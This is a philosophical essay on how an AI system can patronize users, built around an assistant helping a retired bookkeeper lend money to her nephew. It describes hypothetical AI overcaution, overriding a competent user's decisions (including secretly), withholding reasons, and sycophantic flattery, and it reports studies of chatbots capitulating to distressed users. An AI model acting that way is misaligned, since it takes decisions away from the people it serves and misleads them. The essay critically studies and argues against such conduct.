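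Their results also suggest that people can be poor judges of this kind of influence on themselves. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated with whether the hearer thought the persuader had lied or made things up. People also felt that they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. When the researchers followed up five to ten months later, the AI's effect on policy attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Fading influence would not undo a loan that the bookkeeper had already made or refused. It is unclear how far results from paid volunteers chatting with strangers apply to an assistant that someone has relied on for years.

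A more capable system also attracts more users, so its habits reach more people. A condescending bank clerk annoys only the customers of one branch, who can join another queue, but one assistant may hold millions of conversations, and its competitors may have the same habit. Peterson (2024), in *What does AI consider praiseworthy?*, gave six chatbots, chosen in June 2024, statements of what a user was planning to do. Their replies often began with praise such as "That's great to hear!", and they agreed strongly with one another about which ethically relevant actions to praise or criticize. Those models are old now, but the example shows how a phrase can become common across the industry.

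Repetition may make each case less insulting. If an assistant tells everybody that their question is excellent, the compliment isn't evidence of what it expected of the bookkeeper, much as a seat-belt law doesn't single out any driver. But some habits depend on who is asking. An assistant that gives the full repayment table to people who sound young and a soothing summary to people who sound old would apply the same low expectation to a whole generation, none of whom would see what the younger people received. Holroyd's point that praise entrenches a community's values, including its bad ones, applies with more force to a speaker with that many listeners.

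### Recognizing patronizing wording

Researchers who have tried to teach computers to recognize patronizing language first had to decide what to look for. *Don't Patronize Me!* (Pérez-Almendros, Espinosa-Anke and Schockaert, 2020) collected 10,637 paragraphs from news stories in 20 English-speaking countries, all containing words such as "homeless", "refugee" or "disabled". Two annotators marked each paragraph, and a third settled their outright disagreements. They found patronizing or condescending language in 995 paragraphs and sorted the phrases into seven categories, which the researchers grouped under three characters: the savior, the expert and the poet. The right-hand column adapts each category to the bakery loan.

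| Category | What the annotators looked for | What an assistant might write |
|---|---|---|
| Savior: unbalanced power relations | Offering help from above, or granting a right that isn't the author's to give | "You deserve a say in this too." |
| Savior: shallow solution | A small kindness presented as the cure for a deep problem | "One budgeting app will change everything for you." |
| Expert: presupposition | Assumptions without evidence, including stereotypes | "At your age you'll want something simple." |
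| Expert: authority voice | Explaining people's own situation to them, or speaking for them | "What you really need is peace of mind." |
| Poet: metaphor | Comparisons and euphemisms that soften a hard fact | "Your nest egg is off on a little adventure." |
| Poet: compassion | Flowery pity that carries no information | "After so many weary years, your precious few savings..." |
| Poet: the poorer, the merrier | Hardship as the source of admirable qualities | "People who've lived on little know what matters." |

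The researchers excluded openly hostile language because patronizing wording implies superiority while sounding friendly. They also did not count a stark description of suffering as condescending just because it saddens readers. Pérez-Almendros and colleagues later based a competition on the dataset. *PALI-NLP at SemEval-2022 Task 4* (2022) explains that entrants had to write programs to determine whether a paragraph was patronizing and then identify which categories applied.

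Even the annotators found the first of those tasks difficult. The two main annotators' agreement was 41% on a standard measure that corrects for chance, and it rose to 61% when the researchers excluded borderline paragraphs. Of the seven categories, they agreed least about authority voice. That category probably matters most for a capable assistant, since much of its job is explaining people's situations to them.

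The list has larger gaps when applied to an assistant. Pérez-Almendros and colleagues studied how journalists write about vulnerable groups for other readers, rather than how anyone talks to those groups. (They mention an earlier dataset of condescending Reddit replies, which is closer to conversation.) A list of phrases also doesn't reflect who is listening. "Well done for reading it all the way through" is patronizing to the bookkeeper but may be fair praise for her nephew. Several of the worst things the assistant did contained no patronizing wording. The agreement with the altered interest rate and the summary that leaves out the flour supplier are both in faultless professional prose.

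## How does patronizing treatment differ from help?

Most of what the assistant does for the bookkeeper is plain help, such as making a repayment schedule when she asks for one. But people can take offense even at sincere help that does them good, a puzzle the philosopher Adam Cureton examines in *Offensive Beneficence* (2016). Suppose she spends eleven minutes on one of the bank's identity forms, and the assistant then fills in the next one correctly before she has opened it. It meant to save her trouble, and it did. But she is annoyed, since the first form took that long only because her sister called partway through.

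She objects to the assistant's guess that she couldn't manage the form herself. The assistant's good intentions don't answer that complaint, because people who mean well can still be careless about what others are able to do. The form is correct, and she doesn't deny that she is better off with it done, but that doesn't make the guess any better.

Help can also set one person above another. The anthropologist Marcel Mauss studied clan leaders who competed by giving lavish gifts, and wrote that whoever accepts without giving back becomes "client and subservient". *Intergroup Helping as Status Relations* (Nadler and Halabi, 2006) starts from his observation. A bookkeeper who uses an AI system has little to offer in return if it knows more than she does about most things. Payment may ease this, since people don't usually feel inferior to a plumber they have paid. It probably also matters that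 they asked for the plumber's help.

### Answers and hints

The psychologist Arie Nadler distinguishes two kinds of help in *Inter-Group Helping Relations as Power Relations* (2002). Autonomy-oriented help gives people the tools to solve a problem themselves, which implies that they are able to. Dependency-oriented help gives them the whole solution, which implies that they have nothing to contribute, and they will need the helper again next time. For the bookkeeper, the first might be a spreadsheet in which she can change the interest rate and see how the payments change. The second would be a finished schedule that she has to bring back to the assistant for every change.

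Nadler's theory is about groups of unequal status. He predicts that members of the lower-status group will accept full solutions if they think the ranking is fair and fixed, but will avoid them if they think it is unfair and could change, because accepting would amount to admitting they are inferior. Nadler and Halabi tested this in four experiments.

In the first, 67 Israeli undergraduates took a perception test and were all told they were the type that is worse at combining information. Some heard that people generally stay one type, others that their type may change from test to test. They then tried 20 anagrams, most of them extremely difficult, and heard that they had solved 8 while a partner of the better type had solved 14. About half then received a note from the partner with four of the answers and the words "It seems that you're having some difficulty—let me help." Among those who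 got the note, students who thought the types could change rated their mood at 3.2 out of 7, against 4.6 for those who thought the types were fixed. Without a note, the gap was smaller and could have been due to chance. A few students wrote back, including three who had received help and thought the types could change. All three sent some version of "Thanks, but I can handle it myself."

The next two experiments used real groups. An experimenter walked among Arab-Israeli high school students during a test and discreetly pointed to the answers to four hard problems. When he had introduced himself as Jewish, students who had read that the test-score gap between Arab and Jewish Israelis was narrowing felt worse than those who had read that it was constant. When he had introduced himself as an Arab, the text they had read made no clear difference. In the third experiment, his help lowered the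 mood of students who had just read about the achievements of Arab culture, again only if they thought he was Jewish.

The fourth experiment is the most relevant to an assistant, because the students could choose their help. Fifty-six students at one school worked on arithmetic problems, three of which had no solution. For each of these three, they could ask a student at a more prestigious school for the answer, ask for a hint, or work without help. Students who had read praise of their own school and heard that it was catching up never asked for an answer. On average, they worked without help on 1.3 of the three problems and took a hint on the rest. Students who had read the same praise but heard that the gap was constant asked for the answer on an average of 1.2 problems.

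These experiments were small, with about fifteen people in each condition, and they concern rivalry between groups. A retired bookkeeper probably doesn't see herself as part of a group competing with software. But the experiments show that people can react quite differently to identical help, depending on how they see their own position. A finished loan agreement may irritate the bookkeeper if she thinks she could learn to write one in an afternoon, while someone who has never wanted to learn would just be relieved.

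Shi, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Dependency-Oriented Versus Autonomy-Oriented Help*, studied what recipients conclude about the helper. In the first of their three experiments, 120 people in China read that an unnamed country had supported 162 Chinese technology projects. One group read that the support was mostly licenses and training, and the other that it was mostly finished products and components. The first group rated the country's warmth at 5.3 out of 7, and the second at 3.6. The second group also thought the country was less altruistic and more eager to preserve its own status. In a later experiment, the kind of help affected these impressions only when the help was important.

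Recipients may be right to be suspicious. *A wolf in sheep's clothing?* reports five studies by Knab and colleagues with 1,322 people in Germany and Israel. According to the summary in *Redefining power in social psychology*, majority members who felt both threatened by a disadvantaged group and obliged to help it often gave dependency-oriented help. An AI assistant may have no status to defend, but the company that sells it may well earn more if the bookkeeper has to keep using it.

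A full answer can be more respectful than a hint. If a bookkeeper asks for a finished amortization schedule because she wants to spend Saturday in the garden, the respectful reply is to provide it. An assistant that instead sends her an exercise to build her confidence treats her like a pupil.

Designers who want to prevent dependence could easily make this mistake. *Care-Conditioned Neuromodulation for Autonomy-Preserving Supportive Dialogue Agents* (Manir and Oates, 2026) describes a system meant to provide "support without dependency". The system writes several replies and picks the one that scores best on a formula that rewards support for the user's autonomy and penalizes dependency and coercion. Manir and Oates built 2,000 artificial conversations around failures such as overprotection and repeated reassurance, and the system scored better by their formula than a standard fine-tuned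 model. This is weak evidence, because the only human judge preferred the system's replies in just 14 of 24 cases. The approach also assumes that reliance is a risk, which may be true for a lonely person who asks for reassurance forty times a day but is less plausible for the bookkeeper, who relied on calculators for her whole career.

### Four kinds of adviser

People in medicine have argued for decades about how an expert should treat someone who knows less but whose body and life are at stake. *Which AI doctor would you like to see?* (Zohny, Allen and colleagues, 2025) summarizes four models of the doctor-patient relationship that Ezekiel and Linda Emanuel distinguished in 1992. The last column applies each model to the loan.

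| Model | What the doctor does | What the assistant would do |
|---|---|---|
| Paternalistic | Lets her own judgment of the patient's interests trump the patient's preferences | Decides that £10,000 is enough to risk and drafts only that agreement |
| Informative | Supplies the relevant facts and leaves the choice to the patient | Sets out default rates, tax rules and the possible terms, with no opinion |
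| Interpretive | Also helps the patient work out what she values and which option fits | Asks whether she would mind more if she lost the money or if the bakery closed |
| Deliberative | Also argues, as a friend or teacher might, about which values deserve more weight | Tells her that she is giving too little weight to her own old age, and discusses it |

The paternalistic assistant is the most obviously patronizing, though its approach is appropriate in emergencies. If a thief is emptying the user's account, it should freeze the account first and explain afterwards. The other three can also patronize her. An informative assistant does so if she asks what it would do and it withholds its opinion for fear of swaying her. The interpretive one assumes that she doesn't yet know what she values, which is insulting if she told it in her first message. The deliberative one can act like Tsai's Peter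 if it argues about her values but never lets her argue back.

Zohny and colleagues had GPT-4 write a conversation in each style about a woman with breast cancer. In the interpretive conversation, the doctor asks about the patient's work and children, and plans around her wish to avoid chemotherapy. He then tells her, "You're doing a great job of thinking through these decisions." So GPT-4 still produced the kind of praise that Jeppsson and Brandenburg criticize while following instructions for a respectful style.

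The researchers suggest letting patients choose the style, partly to avoid what they call machine paternalism. Their example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which ranked cancer treatments by how much they lengthened life, even though some patients may care more about quality of life. If the bookkeeper tells the assistant to decide the terms, it isn't being paternalistic by doing so. But people may not know which style they want, or may want different styles at different moments. The bookkeeper might want bare facts about tax and a good argument about the size of the loan.

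### The cost of overriding

Some of this disagreement is about consequences, which an example with invented numbers can illustrate. Suppose the bookkeeper would pick the best terms with probability 0.70 on her own, and the system would pick them with probability 0.90. The best terms are worth 100 to her and any others are worth nothing. The system can do as she says, tell her what it thinks and then do as she says, or override her. If it tells her what it thinks, she adopts its view with probability 0.8, and the time and bother of the conversation lower her payoff by 1. Being overridden lowers her payoff by c.

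Doing as she says is worth 70. Telling her is worth 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 70 − 1 = 85. Overriding her is worth 90 − c, so it beats telling her only if c is below 5. A system that didn't consider telling her would compare 90 − c with 70 and override her whenever c was below 20.

The result changes if the system underrates her and thinks that her chance of picking the best terms is only 0.40:

| | Her chance is 0.70 | The system thinks it is 0.40 |
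|---|---|---|
| Do as she says | 70 | 40 |
| Tell her, then do as she says | 85 | 79 |
| Override her | 90 − c | 90 − c |
| Overriding looks best when c is | below 5 | below 11 |

If c is really 8, the system calculates a value of 82 for overriding her and 79 for telling her, so it overrides her. Telling her would have been worth 85, so she ends up 3 worse off because the system underestimated her.

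In general, overriding beats telling her when c < 100(1 − a)(q − p) + t, where p is her chance of being right, q is the system's, a is the chance that she takes advice, and t is the value lost by giving it. The system can therefore go wrong by misjudging her willingness to listen as well as her skill. Suppose it estimates her skill correctly but puts her chance of taking advice at only one in five. Telling her then seems to be worth 73, and overriding seems best at any c below 17. With these numbers, underestimating her willingness to listen does more damage than underestimating her skill with loans.

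The calculation also undervalues telling her, because it assumes that she is as likely to accept bad advice as good. She knows her nephew and could catch some of the system's mistakes. In the best case, she and the system make mistakes independently, and she always recognizes the better answer when she sees both. At least one of them would then be right 97 times in 100, so telling her would be worth 96, which is more than overriding her would be worth even if c is zero.

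On the substitution account, it is a mistake to weigh c against the benefits of overriding someone, because a good enough system could then always justify doing so. Someone who takes a neighbor's car and leaves twice its value in the driveway has still taken it without the neighbor's agreement. Estimating c raises the same problem, since the system would be deciding for the person how much her own authority matters to her. And if c measures only how upset she gets, the system can reduce it to zero by overriding her in secret.

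A defender of the sum could reply that c should include the wrong itself, whether or not she finds out. That answers the point about secrecy, but a large enough benefit would still give an agent the right to override her, contrary to the substitution account. The sum can't settle whether being right could ever give an agent that authority. It does show that, even if only consequences count, the case for overriding is often weaker than it looks.

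### When a machine infers what people want

The sum assumes that the system knows which outcome is best for her. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a person who knows what she wants and a machine that has to infer it from her orders. At each step she gives an order, and the machine either carries it out or does something else. Each possible action has features, such as the rate and length of a loan, and her preferences are the weights she puts on them.

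She sometimes orders an action that isn't the best one. The chance that she orders a given action is proportional to exp(value/β), where value is how good the action is for her and β measures how erratic she is. When β is close to zero, she nearly always orders the best action, and when it is very large, she orders at random. The machine treats her orders as evidence about her weights, then takes the action it estimates is best.

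If the machine's model of the person is otherwise accurate, it does at least as well on average as a machine that always obeys her, and better whenever she is less than perfectly rational. This advantage comes only from sometimes disobeying her. In the long run, the machine follows her orders only when they are the best ones. An erratic person gains more from such a machine in the end, but it learns what she wants more slowly because her orders are poorer evidence of it.

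The gain depends on how the machine models her. Milli and colleagues first consider a machine that misjudges how erratic she is, the same kind of mistake as taking 0.70 for 0.40. The machine that would be best with perfect information combines her orders with its prior expectations about people. If it overestimates how erratic she is, it relies less on her orders and more on those expectations. A simpler machine avoids this by using no prior expectations and choosing the weights that would make her past orders most probable. A wrong β then scales all the weights by the same factor, so the same action still ranks highest. This machine also follows her first order whenever any machine of this general type would.

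Leaving out something she cares about does much more damage. Suppose the assistant assumes that she wants only high returns and low risk. A savings account beats the loan to her nephew on both counts, so the assistant can only interpret her order as a mistake. Milli and colleagues prove that a machine of this kind never follows an order unless some set of preferences it can represent would explain it. In their simulations, machines that left out relevant features obeyed less than they should have and could do worse than a machine that always obeyed. Machines that considered extra, irrelevant features were more obedient and still did better than the one that always obeyed. An assistant is therefore safer if it assumes that she may care about many things it hasn't thought of.

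They also propose a check. The machine obeys its first ten orders and, for each one, works out whether it would have chosen the same action with that order as its only evidence of what she wants. A machine with an adequate picture of her preferences should nearly always agree, so one that often disagrees has probably missed something and should go on obeying. The check improved the performance of machines that had left out features and did not harm the others. The researchers conclude that machines might eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience until then.

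The machine in this model can't talk, so it can't ask why she wants 2% or tell her that the rate looks low, although telling her was the best option in the calculation at any c above 5. The model also gives no value to her making the decision herself. A designer could add that as another feature. If she cares about deciding for herself, a machine without that feature would disobey her too readily.

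Newer systems infer far more about their users. *Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that watches how people use their computers and infers their motives, so that it can meet their underlying needs as well as carry out their requests. Twelve people let it observe them for at least four days. They rated its proposed actions as better at meeting their needs than those of an agent without the inferred motives, and just as useful in the moment. In a separate test, people found its conclusions much deeper than those of an earlier method, though slightly less accurate.

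The researchers illustrate what they mean by depth with a user who prefers a particular writing tool because it reinforces her identity as a "serious" academic. That guess might be true, but few people would enjoy hearing it from their software. An agent that uses it to sort her calendar does little harm, but one that uses it to override her instructions acts as if it understands her motives better than she does.

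### Sparing people disagreement

An assistant can patronize the bookkeeper by agreeing with her as well as by overruling her. Sycophancy is telling people what they want to hear instead of what is true or useful. Suppose she asks the assistant for its honest opinion of lending at 2%. It thinks the rate is a mistake, but it replies that the plan is generous and thoughtful. If it says this because it thinks criticism would crush her, it patronizes her, since it treats a woman who spent decades arguing with auditors as too fragile for a second opinion. In terms of the sum, it does as she says without telling her that it disagrees, and gives up the 15 points between 70 and 85.

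On the underestimation account, the fault is a careless guess about what she can take. On the status account, the fault is humoring her, as people mostly do with those they don't take seriously, instead of disagreeing with her as an equal. But not all flattery is patronizing in these ways. A salesman who praises her judgment to earn a commission may think she can handle the truth but prefer that she not hear it. An assistant that has learned to agree because users reward agreement may be more like the salesman. On the expressive account, the reply could still be patronizing, whatever produced it, if it implies that she needs applause.

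*Adaptive Capitulation* (Lee, 2026) examined a related problem, in which agreeing with a user conflicts with protecting them. In March 2026, Lee sent three commercial models messages from a user who says the day felt like dying and that people treat anyone of thirty as past their prime. The user then asks for something that is supposed to earn respect, which was either a luxury item, a famous partner, or weight loss with the help of drugs and surgery. Claude 4.6 never endorsed or helped with the request in 300 sessions. When the request was for the luxury item, it asked roughly four questions per reply and gave no shopping advice. GPT 5.4 helped with or endorsed the request in 91% of sessions and Grok 4.1 in 99%, though both nearly always added that the thing wouldn't solve the underlying problem. The sessions were close to repeats of nine conversations, so the percentages are weak evidence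 about other users or other wording.

Lee considers both kinds of reply failures. The second kind is the "adaptive capitulation" of the title, in which a model sympathizes with the user's grievance and then helps with the purchase it has just advised against. This may not always be a failure. GPT 5.4 told the user that a bag wasn't why people failed to take her seriously, then offered to help choose one. That is close to telling her and then doing as she says, which came out well in the sum. The argument for holding back is stronger here than with the bookkeeper, because this user did report severe distress. But an adult who has had a terrible day can usually still decide for herself whether to buy a handbag. An assistant can ask whether she is safe, tell her what it thinks of the purchase, and answer the question.

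### Four questions to ask

Four questions are useful for telling help from patronizing treatment. The first is whether the person asked for the help. Uninvited help is often welcome, as when an assistant points out that two digits in an account number are the wrong way round. But an assistant that helps without being asked is acting on its own guess about what the person needs, and it should be more careful about that guess. A request also covers only what the person asked for. Someone who asks the assistant to check the spelling in a letter to her nephew hasn't asked it to make the letter sound less sentimental.

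Whether the assistant is being patronizing also depends on whose decision it is. Correcting the account number doesn't change her decision, since she wanted the money to reach him. The tone of the letter is for her to decide. Some decisions partly belong to other people. If the bank requires proof of identity for any transfer over £10,000, the assistant doesn't patronize her by asking for it, but pretending that the rule exists for her peace of mind would be patronizing.

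It also matters that the assistant gives its real reason, so that she can answer it, as she could when it explained why it wouldn't draft a second mortgage. If the assistant has concluded that she is too old to be lending money, telling her "for your security" doesn't help her.

Finally, it matters whether she can decline the help. The students in the anagram experiment could not really decline the answers in the note, because they had read them by the time they knew what the note was. An assistant can offer answers and wait for her to accept before giving them. Refusing should also be easy, and she should only have to do it once. If she has to turn down the same budgeting lesson every Monday, she has some reason to think the assistant didn't believe her the first time.

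## Can someone who really does know better be patronizing?

People often complain that doctors and older sisters patronize them, and they usually still complain after learning that the doctor or sister was right. This suggests that patronizing someone isn't just underestimating her. If it were, a highly capable assistant could avoid patronizing people by judging them accurately.

Suppose the assistant makes no mistakes about the bookkeeper or the loan. She thinks there is a one-in-ten chance the bakery will fail before repaying her. The assistant puts the chance at four in ten, which is about how often bakeries like this one fail. It knows she reads accounts better than most bank managers and could follow any argument it gave her. It also knows she trusts relatives too easily and would bitterly regret losing the money. It concludes, correctly, that she would be better off not lending, so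 it declines to make the transfer and tells her this is for the best.

On Connelly's account, patronizing someone requires underestimating her, so the assistant is not patronizing the bookkeeper, because it has not rated any of her capacities too low. Connelly could still object that the refusal is paternalistic while denying that it is patronizing. That position is consistent, but "this is for the best" sounds patronizing however well the speaker knows her. A defender might reply that anyone who withholds reasons from a person who can follow them treats her as if she couldn't. That seems true, but then the fault lies in how she is treated, and patronizing her no longer requires a false belief about her.

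On the substitution account, the refusal is wrong even though the assistant is right about her trust in relatives, because neither Shiffrin nor Quong requires the agent to be mistaken about the person.

On the expressive account, the refusal implies that the assistant knows better than the bookkeeper. It does know better about bakeries, but the truth can still be insulting, as when a dinner guest announces that the host is the worst cook in the room. She wouldn't mind hearing the same thing as part of advice she had asked for. She minds the implication that knowing better entitles the assistant to decide, which is false if she is above the competence threshold. The status account leads to a similar conclusion, because the assistant has treated her as someone to whom it owes no explanation, and knowing more about bakeries doesn't give it a higher status than hers.

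So on three of the four accounts, an agent can be right and still patronize her. All three depend on the assumption that better judgment doesn't bring higher standing or a right to decide. Many people in the past would have rejected it.

### When condescension was a compliment

In eighteenth-century England, calling a duke condescending was praise. It meant that he had lowered himself to speak kindly to someone of inferior rank, and writers paired the word with adjectives such as "generous", "humble" and "affable". The Victorians largely dropped this favorable sense. In *Dombey and Son*, in the 1840s, Dickens described a character as "a little condescending, but extremely kind", and the "but" shows that condescension no longer counted as a kindness.

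Theologians had a much older version of the idea. The Greek word *synkatabasis*, in Latin *condescensio*, means going down together with someone. In theology it refers to God's lowering himself to create the world, and to describing God as if he had human passions. In rhetoric it means suiting one's style to the audience. Believers have little reason to resent God's condescension, since they think he does know better and don't regard themselves as his equals.

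A duke who stopped to discuss turnips with a tenant did much the same thing in 1750 as in 1850, and he may have had the same opinion of the tenant's abilities. But by 1850 fewer people accepted that he was the tenant's superior. If both men accept the duke's rank, he gives something up by setting it aside to talk, but if the tenant rejects that rank, the duke is claiming it by appearing to set it aside. The shift from gratitude to resentment therefore fits the status account well and is hard to explain on the underestimation account. It is evidence only of what people resent, though, and their resentment can be mistaken, just as the tenants of 1750 may have been wrong to feel grateful.

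The assistant does know more about lending than the bookkeeper. It can come down to her level in the rhetorical sense, by explaining the risk of default in terms she used at work, and she has no reason to object. But it insults her if it treats its greater knowledge as higher rank. Meriste (2015), in *Can Contempt Serve as a Morally Appropriate Form of Self-Defense*, cites Kant's admission that people sometimes can't help inwardly looking down on others in comparison, and reports Krista Thomason's reading of what Kant called self-conceit, which is thinking that one deserves respect for some talent and not simply as a fellow person. An agent could correctly believe it has the talent and still be wrong about what it deserves.

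### Could the gifted run everyone else's lives?

In 1979, the philosopher Daniel Wikler asked whether greater intelligence could justify controlling people who have less of it. He was writing about adults with mild intellectual disabilities, whose civil liberties the law restricted for their own good. An obvious defense of such laws is that other people can manage these adults' affairs better. By the same reasoning, highly gifted people could take charge of average people's bank accounts, since they could probably manage most things better than average people can. Nobody thinks they may do that, so controlling people with disabilities needs a different justification.

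The answer depends on what competence is. On a relative view, a person is incompetent if she is much less able than others, so a sufficiently capable machine could make the bookkeeper incompetent just by existing. Wikler contrasted this with a threshold view, on which anyone with a certain amount of ability can do the ordinary tasks of life. For example, anyone who knows enough arithmetic to check a restaurant bill will get the same total as a great mathematician. On this view, the gifted have no claim to authority over people above the threshold.

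This seems to settle the matter of the loan, since the bookkeeper is plainly able to make one. But the threshold depends on how hard the tasks are, which people partly decide. The economist Robin Hanson's *Future Incompetence* (2009) quotes a later chapter in which Wikler observes that people with mild disabilities may not seem slow on certain farms but do once they move to the city. The majority arranges city life to suit itself, so less able people can no longer cope, and it then restricts those people's rights in order to protect them.

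Wikler then imagines that some people enhance their intelligence and others don't. He asks whether the enhanced would be entitled to take away everyone else's rights for humanitarian reasons, and answers, "In a word: yes." They would only be doing what the majority does now, and he wonders whether ordinary people object just because it would be happening to them. Hanson turns this into a test for paternalists, who should ask themselves whether they would accept such treatment from people with greatly enhanced minds.

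*Protecting Civil Liberties in a Cognitively Enhanced Future* (2023) replies that classical liberalism lets the competent restrict the liberties of the incompetent for their own good, but doesn't let the enhanced restrict people of normal competence. This answers the relative view well, but it less clearly answers Wikler's later argument, in which normal people fall below the threshold without losing any ability. To protect them, a liberal would also have to limit how difficult more capable agents may make ordinary life. Such a limit seems reasonable. If a bank replaced its two-page loan agreement with four hundred pages that only machines could follow, the bookkeeper might not understand what she was signing, but her confusion would hardly give the bank a reason to take over her savings.

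Much more capable agents can also make ordinary life easier. The assistant could read the four hundred pages and tell her which three clauses might make her lose the house. The law lets people drive if they can see well enough with glasses, and it would similarly be odd to judge her competence without the help she has. So the existence of a better judge is not by itself a reason to move the threshold. A more difficult world is some reason to move it, but an agent that can explain the difficulties has less excuse for taking over.

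Some bioethicists, including Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, defend a sliding scale on which riskier decisions require greater competence. *Competence and Paternalism* (DeMarco, 2002) argues against them. One familiar problem is that the scale can count a person as competent to give one answer to a question but not the other. The bookkeeper might be competent to refuse her nephew the money but not to lend it to him, though she uses the same abilities either way. The scale is also dangerous when an agent with unusual foresight applies it, because that agent would see risks in nearly everything she did and could keep raising the standard.

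*Autonomy, Competence and Non-interference* defends a version in which the person's own values determine how far the threshold rises. If the bookkeeper has always put security first, she would have to meet a higher standard to gamble her savings than someone who enjoys risk. That gives the assistant less room to impose its own idea of danger. But the paper considers the objection that holding people to their stated values limits their freedom too. The bookkeeper may have changed her mind about security when her nephew found premises.

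### Declining to grade people

Supporters of a threshold still have to explain why anyone should ignore the differences in ability above it. John Rawls called properties such as being above a threshold "range properties" and compared them to being inside a circle, where a point near the edge is inside just as much as the center is. But someone could still measure each point's distance from the center, and people could likewise grade one another's judgment.

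In *Respect and the Basis of Equality* (2011), Carter argues that respect requires people to treat one another as "opaque", attending only to each other's outward features as agents and not looking behind these to grade their capacities. He calls this opacity respect. In *Basic Equality Revisited* (2021), he adds that focusing on the threshold doesn't mean denying that abilities vary. Christopher Bennett, in *Intrusive Intervention and Opacity Respect*, uses Carter's idea of "evaluative abstinence" to argue that forcing brain treatments on criminal offenders is disrespectful.

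Opacity respect suggests another reply to the puzzle about accuracy. If the assistant has judged the bookkeeper's general fitness to run her life, it has already done something wrong. An accurate judgment doesn't excuse this, just as understanding her diary well wouldn't excuse a stranger for reading it.

But the assistant can't help her much without a user model, because it needs some idea of what she understands to explain a clause and of what she might miss to warn her. A tutor who refused to evaluate pupils would be useless. Carter has faced a general version of this objection, that his view absurdly rules out people's everyday assessments of each other. In *Opacity Respect, Bureaucracy and Philanthropy* (2019), he considers an account on which individuals owe one another opacity only about basic agential capacities, while the state also owes it about certain others. On this account,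 a friend may notice that the bookkeeper is vague about tax, but shouldn't grade her basic ability to make choices.

This distinction only partly helps the assistant. Whether she knows what a guarantor is seems clearly non-basic. The assistant's conclusion that she trusts relatives too easily is harder to classify, because it could be about her skill at picking borrowers or about her capacity to make up her own mind. It is also unclear whether an assistant that deals with millions of people should meet the standard for individuals or the stricter one for states. And a system that predicts people very well may estimate her general ability without anyone intending it to, since most of what she writes is evidence of that ability.

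It may therefore be more practical to restrict how the assistant uses such estimates than to forbid it to make them, much as a judge can tell jurors to disregard something they have heard. The assistant could use its estimate of her to choose an example or put the important clause first, but not to decide how much say she gets. Carter would probably find this too weak, because it lets the assistant look behind the threshold. But the assistant would sometimes have to look anyway. For example, if she asked the same question five times in an hour and couldn't remember her nephew's name, someone ought to find out whether she was still above the threshold.

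*Respect as an Object of Equal Distribution?* contrasts Carter's idea with Galeotti's view that equal respect means recognizing people as individuals. The bookkeeper would probably want some of both. She would like the assistant to notice that she kept accounts for a living, but not to judge how sensible she is compared with other retired women. The assistant can often avoid guessing by asking whether she wants the interest split out.

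### What makes the expert boss?

Even if the assistant could properly grade the bookkeeper, it would need a further reason to take charge of her decision. The philosopher David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for inferring that someone has authority just because they know best. In a 2006 Cato Unbound debate with Bryan Caplan over whether economists should have extra political power, he asked, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" In a later post, *On Bosses* (2006), he accepted that there can be legitimate bosses but denied that "because I know best" could make them legitimate.

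Caplan replied in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that "because I know best", when it is true, seems a much better reason than "because there are more of us". He may be right about elections, but the bookkeeper isn't appealing to numbers. Her reason for deciding is that the money and the nephew are hers, and the assistant can't answer that with Caplan's comparison.

Estlund argues in *Why Not Epistocracy?* (2003) that rulers have to justify their power in terms that the people they rule could not reasonably reject, and that an objection can be reasonable even if it is mistaken. He applies this to John Stuart Mill's proposal to give educated citizens extra votes. Estlund grants that education helps people rule wisely, but he argues that educated people might, as a group, have other faults that cancel the benefit. For example, the people who sought education might be more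 racist than others, even after receiving it. Opponents of Mill's proposal don't have to prove this, because it is enough that someone could reasonably suspect it.

The bookkeeper could make a similar objection to an assistant that really is the better judge of loans. The company that built it might earn more if she left her savings on deposit, and she can't easily check whether this has affected its advice. The example assumes that the assistant is right, but that assumption gives her no way of knowing it.

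Estlund also discusses an awkward exception in Aristotle, who thought that the wisest person in a city would normally decide better by consulting other people, but that someone so much wiser that others had nothing to contribute ought to rule. Estlund allows different exceptions in *Epistocratic Paternalism* (2019). He thinks interference is sometimes justified when a person falls below some threshold of competence and the interference would prevent sufficiently serious mistakes, as with young children. He adds that being even better at deciding does not entitle anyone to interfere with a person who is already quite competent.

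Joseph Raz gives expertise a larger role. On his account, one person has authority over another if she would do better at what she already has reason to do by following his directions than by working it out herself. She then follows the direction instead of weighing the matter again. If the assistant tells the bookkeeper to declare the interest on her tax return by the end of January, she does well to obey without reading the tax code. Raz excludes matters on which deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly. That probably rules out whether to lend to her nephew, but not how to word the default clause.

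Stephen Darwall objects that an adviser can pass Raz's test without having any authority. If the bookkeeper ignores the assistant's advice about her tax return, she may be foolish and have to pay a fine, but she hasn't disobeyed anyone who was entitled to her obedience. A more modest reading of Raz avoids this problem by treating his test as a guide to when it is sensible to follow someone else's judgment. The bookkeeper can apply the test herself and stop following the assistant if its advice gets worse. If the assistant applied the test for her and then enforced the result, it would commit Estlund's fallacy.

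### Her wish as a reason and her wish as the answer

Groll (2012) argues in *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will* that someone can disrespect a person's will even while doing exactly what he wants because he wants it. In his example, Bob has had a stroke and needs surgery to insert a feeding tube. Bob understands the risks and benefits, and he refuses. In one version, his doctor counts his wish as part of what is good for him, concludes that it makes surgery the worse option for him, and announces that she has decided against surgery because he doesn't want it. Bob gets what he asked for, but he can fairly reply that the decision wasn't hers to make.

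Groll says the doctor treated Bob's will as substantially decisive, meaning that it outweighed everything else in her judgment about what was good for him. She should have treated it as structurally decisive, meaning that it settled what to do and made her opinion about what was good for him irrelevant to that decision. He contrasts Bob with Carl, who needs the same operation but is confused, doesn't grasp the risks and suspects his doctor of a conspiracy. Someone else has to decide for Carl and should weigh his refusal along with everything else, because forcing treatment on him might do him more harm than good, and having some control over his life may be good for him even though he isn't competent to decide. The doctor insults Bob by treating his will the way Carl's should be treated, as one consideration in judging what is good for him.

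This explains why being right doesn't help the assistant. Groll points out that the more evidence people have that an expert's statement is false, the less reason they have to believe it. A competent person's demand doesn't lose its authority in this way. The doctor can know that refusing surgery will do Bob no good and still have to respect his refusal. If the bookkeeper says that the bakery is safe, the assistant can discount her opinion if it has better evidence, but her instruction to lend the money doesn't depend on her being right about the bakery.

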